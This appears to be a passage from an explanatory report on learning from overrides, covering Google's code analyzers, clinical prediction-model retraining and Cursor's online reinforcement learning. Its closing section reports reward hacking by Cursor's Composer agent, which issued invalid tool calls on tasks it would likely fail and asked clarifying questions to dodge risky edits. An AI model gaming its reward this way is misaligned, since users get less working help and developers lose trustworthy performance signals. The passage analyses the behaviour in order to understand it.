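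The rule also works only if complaints reach the checker's owner. Google once let each programmer choose which checkers' results to hide. Programmers hid the faulty results from themselves, which left the faults in place for everyone else. When Google removed those settings, complaints began immediately, and the team discovered that its checker for the C++ language had also been running on files in another language, Objective-C. The checker for HTML, the language of web pages, was so rarely helpful that the team switched it off.

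Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues say the first author chose the 10% figure "somewhat arbitrarily", though they think it suits programmers and note that other companies use a similar limit. A hospital that copied the rule would need to choose its own figure, because Google can usually fix a bug in its online services easily by releasing a new version, while a missed drug interaction may do permanent harm. The kidney-disease alert at Brigham would probably have exceeded a 10% limit on overrides, even though it lowered patients' blood pressure.

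### Effective false positives

A *false positive* is normally a warning about a problem that doesn't exist. Google uses the term **effective false positive** for any warning that the user chooses not to act on, even if the warning is correct. If an analyzer finds a real bug but the programmer ignores the warning because they don't understand it, it is an effective false positive.

An incorrect warning can also avoid the label if the programmer finds it useful and accepts the suggested change. One Java analyzer flags a method called "contains", which checks whether a table includes a value, because programmers often use it when they mean to look for a key. Someone who did mean the value has no bug to fix, but may still accept the suggestion to write "containsValue" because it is clearer.

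Google adopted this definition after several failed attempts to get programmers to use FindBugs, a code analyzer. During one week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of its warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings (1,746) but fixed only 16% (640). Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues concluded that many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. Google's managers generally don't require engineers to use such tools, so engineers can ignore a correct warning, which leaves the bug in place and may add to alert fatigue.

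Counting what users do is also easy, since it doesn't need the independent reviewers that hospital studies rely on. But the count doesn't show whether a warning is bad or users undervalue a good one. Suppose an analyzer detects a security flaw that takes an afternoon to fix, and 30% of the clicks on its warnings are "Not useful". If the flaw could expose millions of customers' records, the warnings may be well worth the annoyance. The formula gives those clicks the same weight as complaints about a missing line of documentation, and 30% is high enough for Google to switch the analyzer off.

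According to Google's book chapter, reviewers might tolerate far more false positives from analyzers that find critical security problems. Some of Google's security teams search the whole codebase for certain problems themselves, so they don't rely on each programmer's reaction. Before adding an analyzer to Tricorder, Google also checks a sample of its warnings by hand for correctness and asks language experts whether the problem matters. After launch, Google uses users' clicks to apply the 10% rule.

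Programmers at Google can't override the alerts for some mistakes. The *compiler*, the software that turns code into a runnable program, won't build code that contains these mistakes. Google does this only for checks that never block correct code, and only after engineers have fixed every existing instance of the mistake in the codebase. If such a check becomes outdated, Google can't learn that from overrides, although people can still complain about it.

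### Why a 5% not-useful rate isn't a 5% override rate

The published usage figures are now historical:

| Daily average | Over 90 days, published in 2015 | January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Code submissions analysed | 31,000 | about 50,000 |
| "Please fix" clicks | 716 | more than 5,000 |
| Automated fixes applied | not given | about 3,000 |
| "Not useful" clicks | 48 | 250 |

The not-useful rate was about 3% in the 2018 figures. In late 2014 it was typically around 5%, or under 4% without the analyzers on probation. The rule's effect on the quality of Google's code is unknown, because neither paper compares Tricorder with a similar system that lacks the rule or counts the bugs missed because the team had disabled an analyzer.

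These rates are far below the 90% common in hospitals, but they include only warnings that somebody clicked on. In the 2015 data, the analyzers produced about 93,000 findings a day, and people clicked "Please fix" or "Not useful" on fewer than 1% of them. Most of the rest never appeared in the review, because they concerned lines the author hadn't changed. The team couldn't measure how many findings people saw, so it couldn't calculate an override rate.

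The not-useful rate also measures effective false positives incompletely. Google defines a warning that a programmer silently ignores as an effective false positive, but the formula doesn't count it. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the rate also misses successes, because many programmers fix problems in their own editors without clicking anything. They defend clicks as a good signal of "developer annoyance", which is a narrower and more plausible claim. Google's book chapter puts the overall effective false-positive rate at "just below 5%", but this figure is probably the click rate.

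### AI-written comments and fixes

Google has since added review comments from a language model. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, AutoCommenter, which Google trained partly on human reviewers' comments that linked to its coding guidelines. About 3,000 volunteers began using it in July 2022. After several months, only 54% of the comments that received a response had a positive one, and the team wanted 80% before a wider release.

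To find out what was wrong, 15 programmers rated about 370 of these comments without knowing how the original users had responded. They found 60% useful. Of the rest, some were correct but trivial, such as a request to add a missing full stop, and some cited a page of dense guidance without making clear what to change. The team blocked comments about 22 guideline pages and rewrote the summaries of pages that appeared often, which was enough to reach 80%. It had already blocked comments based on an outdated Python guideline, because retraining the model would have taken too long. In the notation used earlier, these repairs changed *s* but not *θ*.

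The 80% target allows twice the share of negative responses that would put a Tricorder analyzer on probation. Meeting the target was also a condition for release, and Vijayvergiya and colleagues don't describe a penalty for falling below it later.

Clicks captured only part of how programmers responded to AutoCommenter. Users clicked a response to only about 10% of its comments in code review, a rate comparable to that of Google's other automated checks. The researchers estimated from later versions of the code that programmers resolved about 40% of all comments. The remaining 60% or so were effective false positives, even though more than 80% of the clicks were favourable. The estimate is rough because it depends on a manual check of 40 cases.

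Another Google tool proposes code edits in response to human reviewers' comments. According to DX's *Reducing Code Review Time at Google*, the tool produced an edit for about half of eligible comments, and reviewers accepted 63% of those edits. Code authors previewed 34% of the accepted edits and applied 70% of those they previewed. The 70% figure therefore describes only the last step. Multiplying all four figures gives 7.5%, the reported share of reviewers' comments that the tool addressed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) notes that applying an edit doesn't establish that it fixed the reviewer's concern.

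Google also sells an AI reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, for projects on GitHub. In November 2025, Google Cloud introduced a preview of "persistent memory", which stores earlier interactions as context for later ones. Augment Code, which sells a competing tool, reports that the reviewer stores a programmer's disagreement once the code change is complete and updates its internal rules. If so, a rejection can alter later reviews without any analyzer's author reading it. This differs from Cursor's automatic training on which suggestions users accept. Augment Code suggests tracking whether repeated false alarms become rarer, but gives no results.

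Programmers are no longer the only ones who respond to warnings. By 2026 AI was generating 75% of Google's new code, which people then reviewed, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that language models tend to act on false alarms that a person would ignore. In one test outside Google, programs had to accept network connections, which an analyzer flagged as risky. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite being told to prioritize the task. Tricorder's rule depends on somebody objecting to a bad warning. If a model acts on the warning and the reviewer doesn't notice, the not-useful rate stays low and the analyzer's author has no reason to fix the analyzer.

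## Clinical prediction models: locked versions, retraining and distorted feedback

When users reject a warning from a hand-written rule, staff at Vanderbilt or Google can find the faulty part of the rule and edit it. A clinical prediction model, such as one for sepsis, is harder to correct because no single parameter corresponds to a doctor's complaint. The maker usually has to retrain the model on newer records, which may be misleading because the model's advice has influenced what happened to the patients.

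### Disagreeing with a locked model

CHARTwatch, a model at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, predicts which patients on the medical wards will deteriorate. According to *From compute to care*, its main program runs every hour, collecting patients' details, laboratory results and vital signs, calculating their risk, and paging doctors about anyone at high risk.

Suppose a doctor examines a patient after one of these pages and decides that the patient is fine. If the patient's measurements are the same when the program recalculates the score an hour later, the score will be the same too, because the doctor's opinion isn't an input. The doctor can affect the score indirectly, for instance by ordering a blood test, but the new result changes only the input *x*, not the parameters *θ*.

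*AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI that changes over time, reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, and that makers generally lock them after authorisation. Regulation is part of the reason. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. If doctors' responses continually altered a model, hospitals would soon be using a version the FDA had never reviewed.

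### Agreeing on changes in advance

A device maker can submit an optional **predetermined change control plan**, which describes future changes to the device and how the maker will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without another submission.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) became final in December 2024, and the agency reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan have three parts:

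- **Description of modifications:** each planned change, the reason for it, its expected effect on performance, how often updates will happen, and whether they will be the same at every hospital.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the results a new version must achieve.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the maker will reduce the risks.

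A webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025) gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan lets the maker retrain the software to find cancers faster, provided accuracy stays above a set level. The maker can release a version that is 20% faster and equally accurate without another submission. But it needs a new submission if it also wants to change the dose of the imaging drug used with the system, because the plan didn't include that change.

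The FDA will also consider plans for automatic updates, in which software changes the model without a person approving each change. It suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" on these updates and discuss them with the agency early. Every change must still be specific and testable, and the device must keep its intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes the 2025 version as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

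A maker could in principle propose to retrain a model on clinicians' responses, but it would have to explain in advance how it would turn overrides into training data and how it would check that the new model was better. A plan to learn from whatever doctors rejected, without those details, would probably be too vague.

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a research letter that identified 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The reported figures are not broken down by the data used for retraining, so it is unclear whether any of the 43 devices is updated on clinicians' responses.

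One device that has used its plan is Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its maker retrained the locked model. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and the maker excluded from the test set any patient whose data it had used for training. None of these steps requires a doctor to have overridden the earlier version.

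### How a wrong prediction can become a correct record

Retraining is risky when a model's predictions affect the outcomes it is later trained on. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, consider a model that predicts death in intensive care. Suppose it wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctors trust the prediction and switch the patient to palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of cure, and the patient dies. The hospital's records now contain a death that the model appears to have predicted correctly. A new version trained on those records will be more likely to predict death for similar patients.

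Adam and colleagues simulated this with records of 31,269 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, about 10% of whom had died. They trained a model on some of the records and then updated it on successive batches of the rest. When the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, the simulation could change that patient's label to "died", with a probability that depended on how much the clinicians trusted the model. With full trust, every false prediction of death became a recorded death.

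The model's *false positive rate*, the share of true survivors for whom it predicted death, began at 20%. Under full trust, it kept rising as the model was updated. The researchers reset the threshold after every update to bring the rate back to 20%, but they had to use the corrupted records, so the resets didn't work on new patients with correct labels. The rise was worse when they left the threshold unchanged.

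A developer who monitored only AUC would have missed this, because the model still ranked patients in nearly the same order even as it predicted death for more and more of them.

The simulation also gives a reason to leave some models locked. When false predictions corrupted the labels, a model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did better than one updated every year. It did much worse when predictions had no effect on the labels.

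### One round of retraining

An invented example shows why resetting the threshold fails. Suppose that, of 1,000 new patients, 900 would survive with normal treatment and 100 would die. The model predicts death for 180 of the 900 who would survive, a false positive rate of 20%, and for 70 of the 100 who would die.

If clinicians follow every prediction, and every wrongly flagged patient dies, the hospital records 280 deaths instead of 100. These include all 250 patients the model flagged, so its predictions of death appear to have been right every time, when only 70 (28%) were.

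The developer now retrains the model and resets the threshold so that it flags 20% of recorded survivors. Only 720 recorded survivors remain, and the old threshold flagged none of them, so the developer has to lower it to flag 20%, or 144 people. If the new model ranks patients in the same order, it will flag those 144 as well as the original 180. That makes 324 of the 900 people who would have survived, or 36%, although the rate calculated from the records is still 20%.

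Now suppose clinicians override half of the 180 false predictions, chosen at random, and continue treatment. Those 90 patients survive, and the records about them are correct. The same calculation gives a much smaller increase:

| Share of false predictions that clinicians follow | Recorded deaths | True false positive rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% |
| Half | 190 | 28% |
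| All | 280 | 36% |

An override can improve the next version of a model even if nobody logs it, because the next model trains on the patient's survival. The example exaggerates the speed of this process because it resets the threshold using only the newest patients, whereas Adam and colleagues also kept the original training data.

Their simulations support the same conclusion. When clinicians relied on their own judgement part of the time, the false positive rate rose more slowly. This was true across a range of clinician error rates, which mattered much less than the model's error rate.

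Adam and colleagues also tried letting clinicians' trust fall as the model got worse. This helped one type of model but not another, whose threshold rose in a way that made it look better on the original data. Both tests optimistically assumed that clinicians learned the model's error rate from uncorrupted records. In a real hospital, they might see only corrupted records, in which the model's false predictions look correct.

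The researchers call their work a worst-case analysis. Doctors don't usually withdraw treatment because of one risk score, and a patient wrongly expected to die may well survive anyway. The mechanism also works only if acting on a prediction makes it more likely to come true, which isn't the case for most medical warnings.

### Finding the corrupted records

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, looked for ways to limit the damage, such as choosing the first threshold more carefully. On the intensive care data, the threshold with the best initial F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, had a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, performed better on average over the long run.

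Human correction limited the model's deterioration more than a stricter threshold did. The researchers compared a model with a 20% false positive rate, where correction kept half of the errors out of the records, with a model that had a 10% rate and no correction. Both began by corrupting about the same number of labels, but the first deteriorated considerably less. A stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, whereas random correction also removes some of the model's most confident errors. Real clinicians may help less, since they might be most reluctant to override very confident predictions.

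A developer can estimate how many labels the model has corrupted. If the false positive rate is *γ* and clinicians follow every prediction, the expected number is

recorded survivors × *γ* / (1 − *γ*).

In the example above, this gives 720 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 180 patients. Identifying those patients is much harder. Adam and colleagues simulated the same kind of label corruption in data about income and credit risk, then tested three methods for finding the wrong labels. None did well, and none beat guessing on the credit data.

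Leaving every new patient the model had flagged out of retraining was a crude remedy, but it was the most effective one on the intensive care data. In the example, the developer would discard 250 of the 1,000 patients, including the 70 whose deaths the model had correctly predicted. The only deaths left in the new data would be the 30 the model had missed.

If clinicians are asked whether a prediction was right, seeing it may already have influenced their answer. Adam and colleagues suggest recording a clinician's opinion before and immediately after the prediction appears, but only for a random sample of patients, to limit disruption to clinical work. An ordinary override log has only the clinician's response after seeing the prediction, so if a doctor follows the advice, the log doesn't show whether they would have made the same decision alone.

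### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

Most warnings are meant to prevent what they predict, and this distorts the records in the opposite direction. Suppose a model warns that a patient is deteriorating, the doctor gives antibiotics, and the patient recovers. The warning was correct and useful, but a developer who checks only whether the patient deteriorated will count it as a false alarm.

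Overrides also distort the comparison between predictions and outcomes. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, each has a 40% risk of deteriorating without extra treatment. Doctors heed the warning for 100 of them and give the treatment, which halves the risk, so 20 deteriorate. They override the warning for the other 100, and 40 deteriorate. Judged by outcomes alone, the overridden warnings look twice as accurate as the heeded ones.

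If the developer retrains on all 200 patients, the new model will estimate a 30% risk for similar patients, since 60 of the 200 deteriorated. If the hospital shows a warning only above 35%, the warnings will stop. Without them, doctors may stop giving the extra treatment, which would return the risk to 40%. A later retraining might then bring the warnings back.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) analysed this problem mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They found that when a risk score already guides treatment, its replacement can estimate risks wrongly, because the old score has affected the outcomes.

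Training only on overridden warnings may not solve the problem, even though the model's advice didn't change those patients' treatment. Doctors tend to override a warning when a patient looks well, perhaps because of something the model can't measure, so these patients may have had a lower risk all along than others with the same test results.

The best real-world evidence on the size of this distortion comes from CHARTwatch. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts. The clinicians had expected 36, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Clinicians took more clinical action when they agreed with an alert, so their opinions affected what the hospital later recorded about its patients.

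Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining with realistic values drawn from the survey and a review of patients' charts. The case closest to CHARTwatch assumed that about 10% of alerts led to an effective intervention. Any one retraining changed AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time. The hospital could therefore probably retrain the model once without much harm, but repeated retraining would need more care.

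They also tested leaving out patients who had an alert and didn't deteriorate, and found that this may help. But some of those patients were never in danger, and a doctor who dismissed the alert was right. Leaving them out discards the evidence of the model's false alarms.

### Treating overrides as preferences

Adam and colleagues focused on patients' outcomes, which overrides affect only indirectly. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, April 2026) proposes training on the overrides themselves. The method comes from chatbot development, where people choose the better of two answers and a *reward model* learns to score the kind they prefer higher. A doctor who rejects a recommended treatment and chooses another has made a similar comparison.

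Since doctors override recommendations for different reasons, Singh and colleagues distinguish five types of override and propose a different response to each:

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What should change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something about the patient that the system doesn't | The patient information the system uses | The patient admits to not taking a medicine |
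| Judgment | Has the same information and disagrees | The reward model | An experienced doctor rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6 |
| Workflow | Agrees but can't act now | Nothing, and the override stays out of the training data | There is no time to counsel the patient at this visit |
| Protocol | Has to follow a local rule | The system's information about local rules | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval |
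| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | The estimate of the clinician's capability, and perhaps the support offered | A nurse practitioner has never started patients on the drug |

Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so software would have to infer the type from the treatment they chose instead, their earlier overrides, their colleagues' decisions and any reason they gave. Hospitals' experience with reason codes suggests that the stated reasons will often be unhelpful. A clinician may also be unwilling to tell their employer that they don't feel able to start a treatment.

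The proposed system estimates each clinician's capability in a particular area, such as heart failure, as a number *κ* between 0 and 1. The capability determines a weight:

*β*(*κ*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*κ*.

The constant *β*₀ gives every clinician some influence, and *β*₁ sets how much more a capable one receives. The probability that a clinician prefers their own choice *a* to the recommendation *r* is then

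*σ*(*β*(*κ*) × [*R*(*a*) − *R*(*r*)]).

*R* is the value of each treatment for that patient, which also depends on the organisation's payment contract. The function *σ* converts any number into a probability, and gives 50% when the two treatments are equally good. If one treatment is better by 1 unit, a clinician with a weight of 1.0 would choose it about 73% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.3 about 57% of the time. The first clinician's choice is therefore stronger evidence of which treatment is better.

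### When 35 of 50 doctors reject a sound treatment

Singh and colleagues illustrate the proposal with SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that reduce the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26% and that guidelines recommend for certain patients. Suppose a system advises 50 primary care doctors to start such patients on one. Fifteen do, but 35 don't feel confident enough and refer the patient to a cardiologist, which delays treatment.

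A system that gave every doctor's choice equal weight would learn that referral is better, by 35 votes to 15, and stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this **suppression bias**, the loss of correct advice because many recipients find it too difficult to follow. The doctors need help starting the drug, such as a checklist of safe test results and doses. Clinicians at Vanderbilt similarly suggested training staff instead of switching off alerts about suicide risk.

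The weights are meant to prevent this. Singh and colleagues give the reluctant doctors a capability of about 0.2, but give no values for the other doctors or for the two constants. Suppose the 15 doctors who start the drug have a capability of 0.9, with *β*₀ = 0.1 and *β*₁ = 1. Each reluctant doctor then has a weight of 0.3, and each of the others 1.0. In a simple weighted count, referral gets 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 and the drug 15 × 1.0 = 15, so the system keeps recommending the drug.

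With *β*₀ = 1 and *β*₁ = 0.5, the weights are 1.1 and 1.45. Referral scores higher, 38.5 to 21.75, so the system suppresses good advice even though it takes capability into account. The full training formula applies the weight twice, which further favors the more capable doctors, but referral still scores higher with these values. Singh and colleagues describe their method as correcting the majority's mistake, but whether it does depends on constants that someone has to choose.

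It also depends on measuring capability correctly. The proposed system judges a clinician partly by how well the reward model predicts their choices. If an early version of that model has learned to score referral higher, the system will rate the 35 doctors who refer as more capable than the 15 who start the drug, and retraining would then strengthen the error.

Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity. They would begin with rough estimates based on credentials and experience, and would reject a trained model if the actions it rated more highly were associated with worse patient outcomes. But it is hard to tell whether a treatment caused an outcome, for the same reasons that retraining on outcomes is difficult. For example, sicker patients may be more likely to get a referral, and would do worse whatever their doctor decided.

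Even when capability is measured well, giving more weight to the most experienced doctors will spread any bad habit they share. Doctors also can't override a recommendation they never see, so if the system suppresses one by mistake, no override will reveal it, as with hidden drug alerts. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally showing recommendations that the model ranks low, and monitoring which ones the system has stopped making.

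Payment can also affect overrides. Under contracts that pay for each visit, a referral brings in money, while starting the drug may not. A model trained on those overrides could learn what is profitable. Singh and colleagues therefore want to use their method where contracts pay for results, such as controlled blood pressure. They argue that it especially suits long-term care, because clinicians see the same patients repeatedly and the system can track their outcomes.

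Singh and colleagues work for Altitude, a company building such a system, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. Their paper contains no test of whether the method improves recommendations or patients' health. They wrote that validation was "underway" and that they would report it separately.

### Evidence from models in use

There appears to be no published evidence that a deployed clinical model has improved because clinicians overrode it. Adam and colleagues used simulations, as did Colacci and colleagues for the retraining part of their study. Fibresolve's maker retrained a real device, but the published description of its change process doesn't attribute the update to overrides.

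Singh and colleagues report that in Altitude's early attempts to improve its recommendations using clinicians' feedback, some recommendations gradually disappeared because the clinicians overriding them lacked the skill to carry them out. This would mean that the system learned from the overrides and became worse as a result. Singh and colleagues give no figures, so readers can't check how many recommendations disappeared or whether patients were worse off.

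Hospitals often don't publish how well a model performs after they start using it, which makes improvement hard to detect. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a 2023 review, found that about two-thirds of studies of sepsis models in use did not report the models' real-world performance. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported marked declines.

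## Cursor: a coding assistant retrained on what users accept and reject

Most clinical models stay locked between occasional releases. By contrast, the maker of Cursor, an AI code editor, has retrained some of its models several times a day on what programmers had just accepted or rejected. The company described the method in September 2025 for Tab, Cursor's autocomplete feature, and in 2026 extended it to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. It has also described two occasions when Composer learned during training to avoid bad scores without doing better work.

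SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to Cursor (2026). On November 30, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product is now called Grok Build. The performance figures for Tab and Composer come from Cursor itself.

### How a rejection reaches the model

Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the programmer's next edit. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it or carry on working. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe what happens next:

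1. The software records whether the programmer accepted the suggestion.
2. It converts the response into a *reward*, a number that is positive for an acceptance and negative for a rejection.
3. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs with high rewards become more likely and outputs with low rewards less likely.
4. Cursor releases the updated model to users, whose responses supply the data for the next update.

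Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours if they are evenly spread, although not every request leads to a suggestion. Since a single rejection has so little effect, a programmer who rejects a bad suggestion could see it again an hour later.

Training by reward is called *reinforcement learning*, the "RL" in the post's title. Tab uses a form of it called a *policy gradient* method. Let *x* be the code the programmer is working on, *a* the model's output (a particular suggestion, or none), *R* the reward, and *π*(*a* | *x*; *θ*) the probability that a model with parameters *θ* produces that output. Each update follows the average, over recent cases, of

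*R* × ∇ log *π*(*a* | *x*; *θ*).

The part after the multiplication sign is the direction that changes the parameters to make that output more likely. A positive reward moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way. Since the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 100%, making a rejected suggestion less likely makes the alternatives, including showing nothing, more likely.

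This calculation works only if the outputs came from the model being updated. User responses to an older version may concern suggestions the current one no longer makes. Cursor therefore has to keep releasing new versions to get usable data, which is why the speed of the loop matters so much.

The method also needs some randomness in the model's output, because training has to compare different outputs to see which ones users accept. The same code can therefore produce different suggestions even when the model hasn't changed. To test whether Tab had learned something, a researcher would have to run each case many times on the old and new versions and compare how often each suggestion appeared.

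Jackson and colleagues don't define a rejection precisely. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which re-creates the loop with an open coding assistant, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A suggestion therefore counts as rejected even if the programmer only stopped to answer the phone. Google's not-useful rate leaves out such silent responses, so the two measures aren't comparable.

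### Why a suggestion needs a 25% chance of acceptance

Programmers find wrong suggestions distracting, so Tab has to predict when to suggest nothing as well as what to suggest. Jackson and colleagues explain how a reward can teach this. If the developers want Tab to show a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of being accepted, they could give an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0.

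If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. If programmers would accept a suggestion 40% of the time, showing it earns an average of 0.15, more than the 0 for showing nothing. If they would accept it 10% of the time, showing it earns an average of −0.15, so a model trained to maximise the reward will show nothing. The 25% limit follows from the rewards, so nobody has to program it into the editor.

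The developers can set any other limit *t* by rewarding an acceptance with 1 − *t* and a rejection with −*t*, which makes the expected reward *p* − *t*. Tab's limit can be fairly high, because a programmer who isn't shown a useful suggestion just types the line.

Tab's real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more edits there. At least in the simple version, the reward doesn't depend on whether the accepted code works.

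Cursor could instead have left the model unchanged and filtered its output, much as researchers at Vanderbilt proposed to hide drug alerts that doctors would probably reject. Jackson and colleagues describe such a filter, which Parth Thakkar found in a rival assistant, GitHub Copilot, in 2022. It calculated a score from 11 facts, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. A rejection could therefore affect whether the next suggestion appeared, but it didn't change the filter itself, so this wasn't learning from overrides in the sense used here.

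### Fewer suggestions, about as many acceptances

Jackson and colleagues report that the new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. They don't give the original acceptance rate or say whether 28% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. A relative increase is more likely, since the accompanying chart shows percentage improvements. In that case, the number of accepted suggestions changed by a factor of

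0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01,

which means that it barely changed.

Suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 30% of them. The new model would show 790 in the same situations, with an acceptance rate of 38.4%:

| | Shown | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| New model | 790 | 303 | 487 |

Programmers would get almost the same amount of accepted help with 213 fewer unwanted interruptions. That is a benefit if wrong suggestions break their concentration, but it's different from the model writing better code. An otherwise identical model that withheld 210 suggestions users would have rejected would raise the acceptance rate from 30% to 38%. Nearly all of the reported increase could therefore come from better decisions about when to show a suggestion.

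The new model probably withholds some suggestions that programmers would have accepted, and makes up for them with better suggestions elsewhere. The two published percentages don't separate these effects, and they count a one-word suggestion the same as a ten-line one.

Tab is still strong evidence that overrides can change a model. Its developers built the procedure that turns rejections into parameter changes, so readers don't have to infer the connection from the order of events, as they do with the matching edits at Vanderbilt. It is less clear how much of the reported gain came from this procedure, because Jackson and colleagues don't say what else differed between the two models.

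### Composer and the five-hour cycle

Composer takes a written request, such as "fix this bug", then reads files, edits code and runs commands until it has finished. Its developers train it mainly on simulated tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes having the model attempt each task several times, scoring the solutions, and updating the parameters to favour the better ones. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well, but the programmer's behaviour is much harder to reproduce.

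The developers therefore also train the model on real users' responses, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They collect billions of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, from users' sessions with the current version. They convert the responses into rewards and use these to update the model. They then run the new version through automated tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn from their own engineers' work, and release it if it shows no serious decline. The full cycle takes about five hours.

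For Composer 1.5, the developers tested the new version in an *A/B test*, in which some users get the old version and others the new one during the same period. The new version's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. The first two changes are small. If 100 of every 1,000 responses had drawn a dissatisfied follow-up, a 3.13% fall would leave about 97. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

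A falling rejection rate would be weaker evidence. Suppose users reject 30% of Composer's edits in April, Cursor releases a new version on May 1, and users reject 24% in May. Part of the fall may be due to new users or easier tasks.

An A/B test in May would try both versions on the same mix of users and tasks. If users rejected 25% of the old version's edits and 24% of the new version's, the new version could account for only one percentage point of the six-point fall. Samal and colleagues' trial of the kidney-disease alert at Brigham made the same kind of comparison.

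An A/B test measures only the outcomes the company chooses. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than whether somebody clicked "accept", because it accounts for users who change their minds. But an edit can stay because nobody read it carefully. And if the training reward included how long edits lasted, longer-lasting edits would mainly show that the training had worked as designed.

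### Avoiding rejection without doing better work

Researchers call it **reward hacking** when a model improves its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The model need not intend to cheat, because training reinforces whatever earns a higher reward, including behaviour that the developers never thought to penalise. Jackson and colleagues give two examples from Composer.

One involved *tool calls*, the commands Composer issues to read a file or run a program. The developers originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, presumably because it looked like faulty data. Composer then began issuing invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

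In policy gradient training, an ordinary failure has a negative reward, which makes the behaviour behind it less likely. Examples with broken tool calls were discarded and had no effect, so broken calls became relatively more likely on tasks where most honest attempts failed. If two of ten attempts at a hard task succeeded and the other eight ended in broken calls, the training data would contain only the two successes, even though eight users would still have no solution. The developers corrected this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

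In the other example, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward came from its edits, so a bad edit could lower the score but a question couldn't. Some of the questions were probably worthwhile, since the developers want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never shifted back towards editing, however many questions Composer asked, and the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if the developers hadn't intervened.

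An invented example shows what this does to a rejection rate. Suppose users give Composer 60 easy tasks, on which they accept 80% of its edits, and 40 hard ones, on which they accept 15%:

| | Edits attempted | Accepted | Rejected | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer attempts every task | 100 | 54 | 46 | 46% |
| Composer asks a question on every hard task | 60 | 48 | 12 | 20% |

The rejection rate falls by more than half, but users get six fewer acceptable edits unless the questions lead to successful edits later. The rate excludes the questions because users neither accept nor reject them. An A/B test that measured only the share of edits users kept would also have favoured the second version, though counting dissatisfied messages might have revealed the problem.

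Tab's example rewards help explain why the same incentive is useful in Tab and harmful in Composer. If an accepted edit earns 0.75, a rejected edit −0.25 and a question 0, then a question has a higher expected reward than any edit with less than a 25% chance of acceptance. Tab is meant to make no suggestion in such cases, and the programmer keeps typing. Composer's user, however, has asked for work and may be waiting for it.

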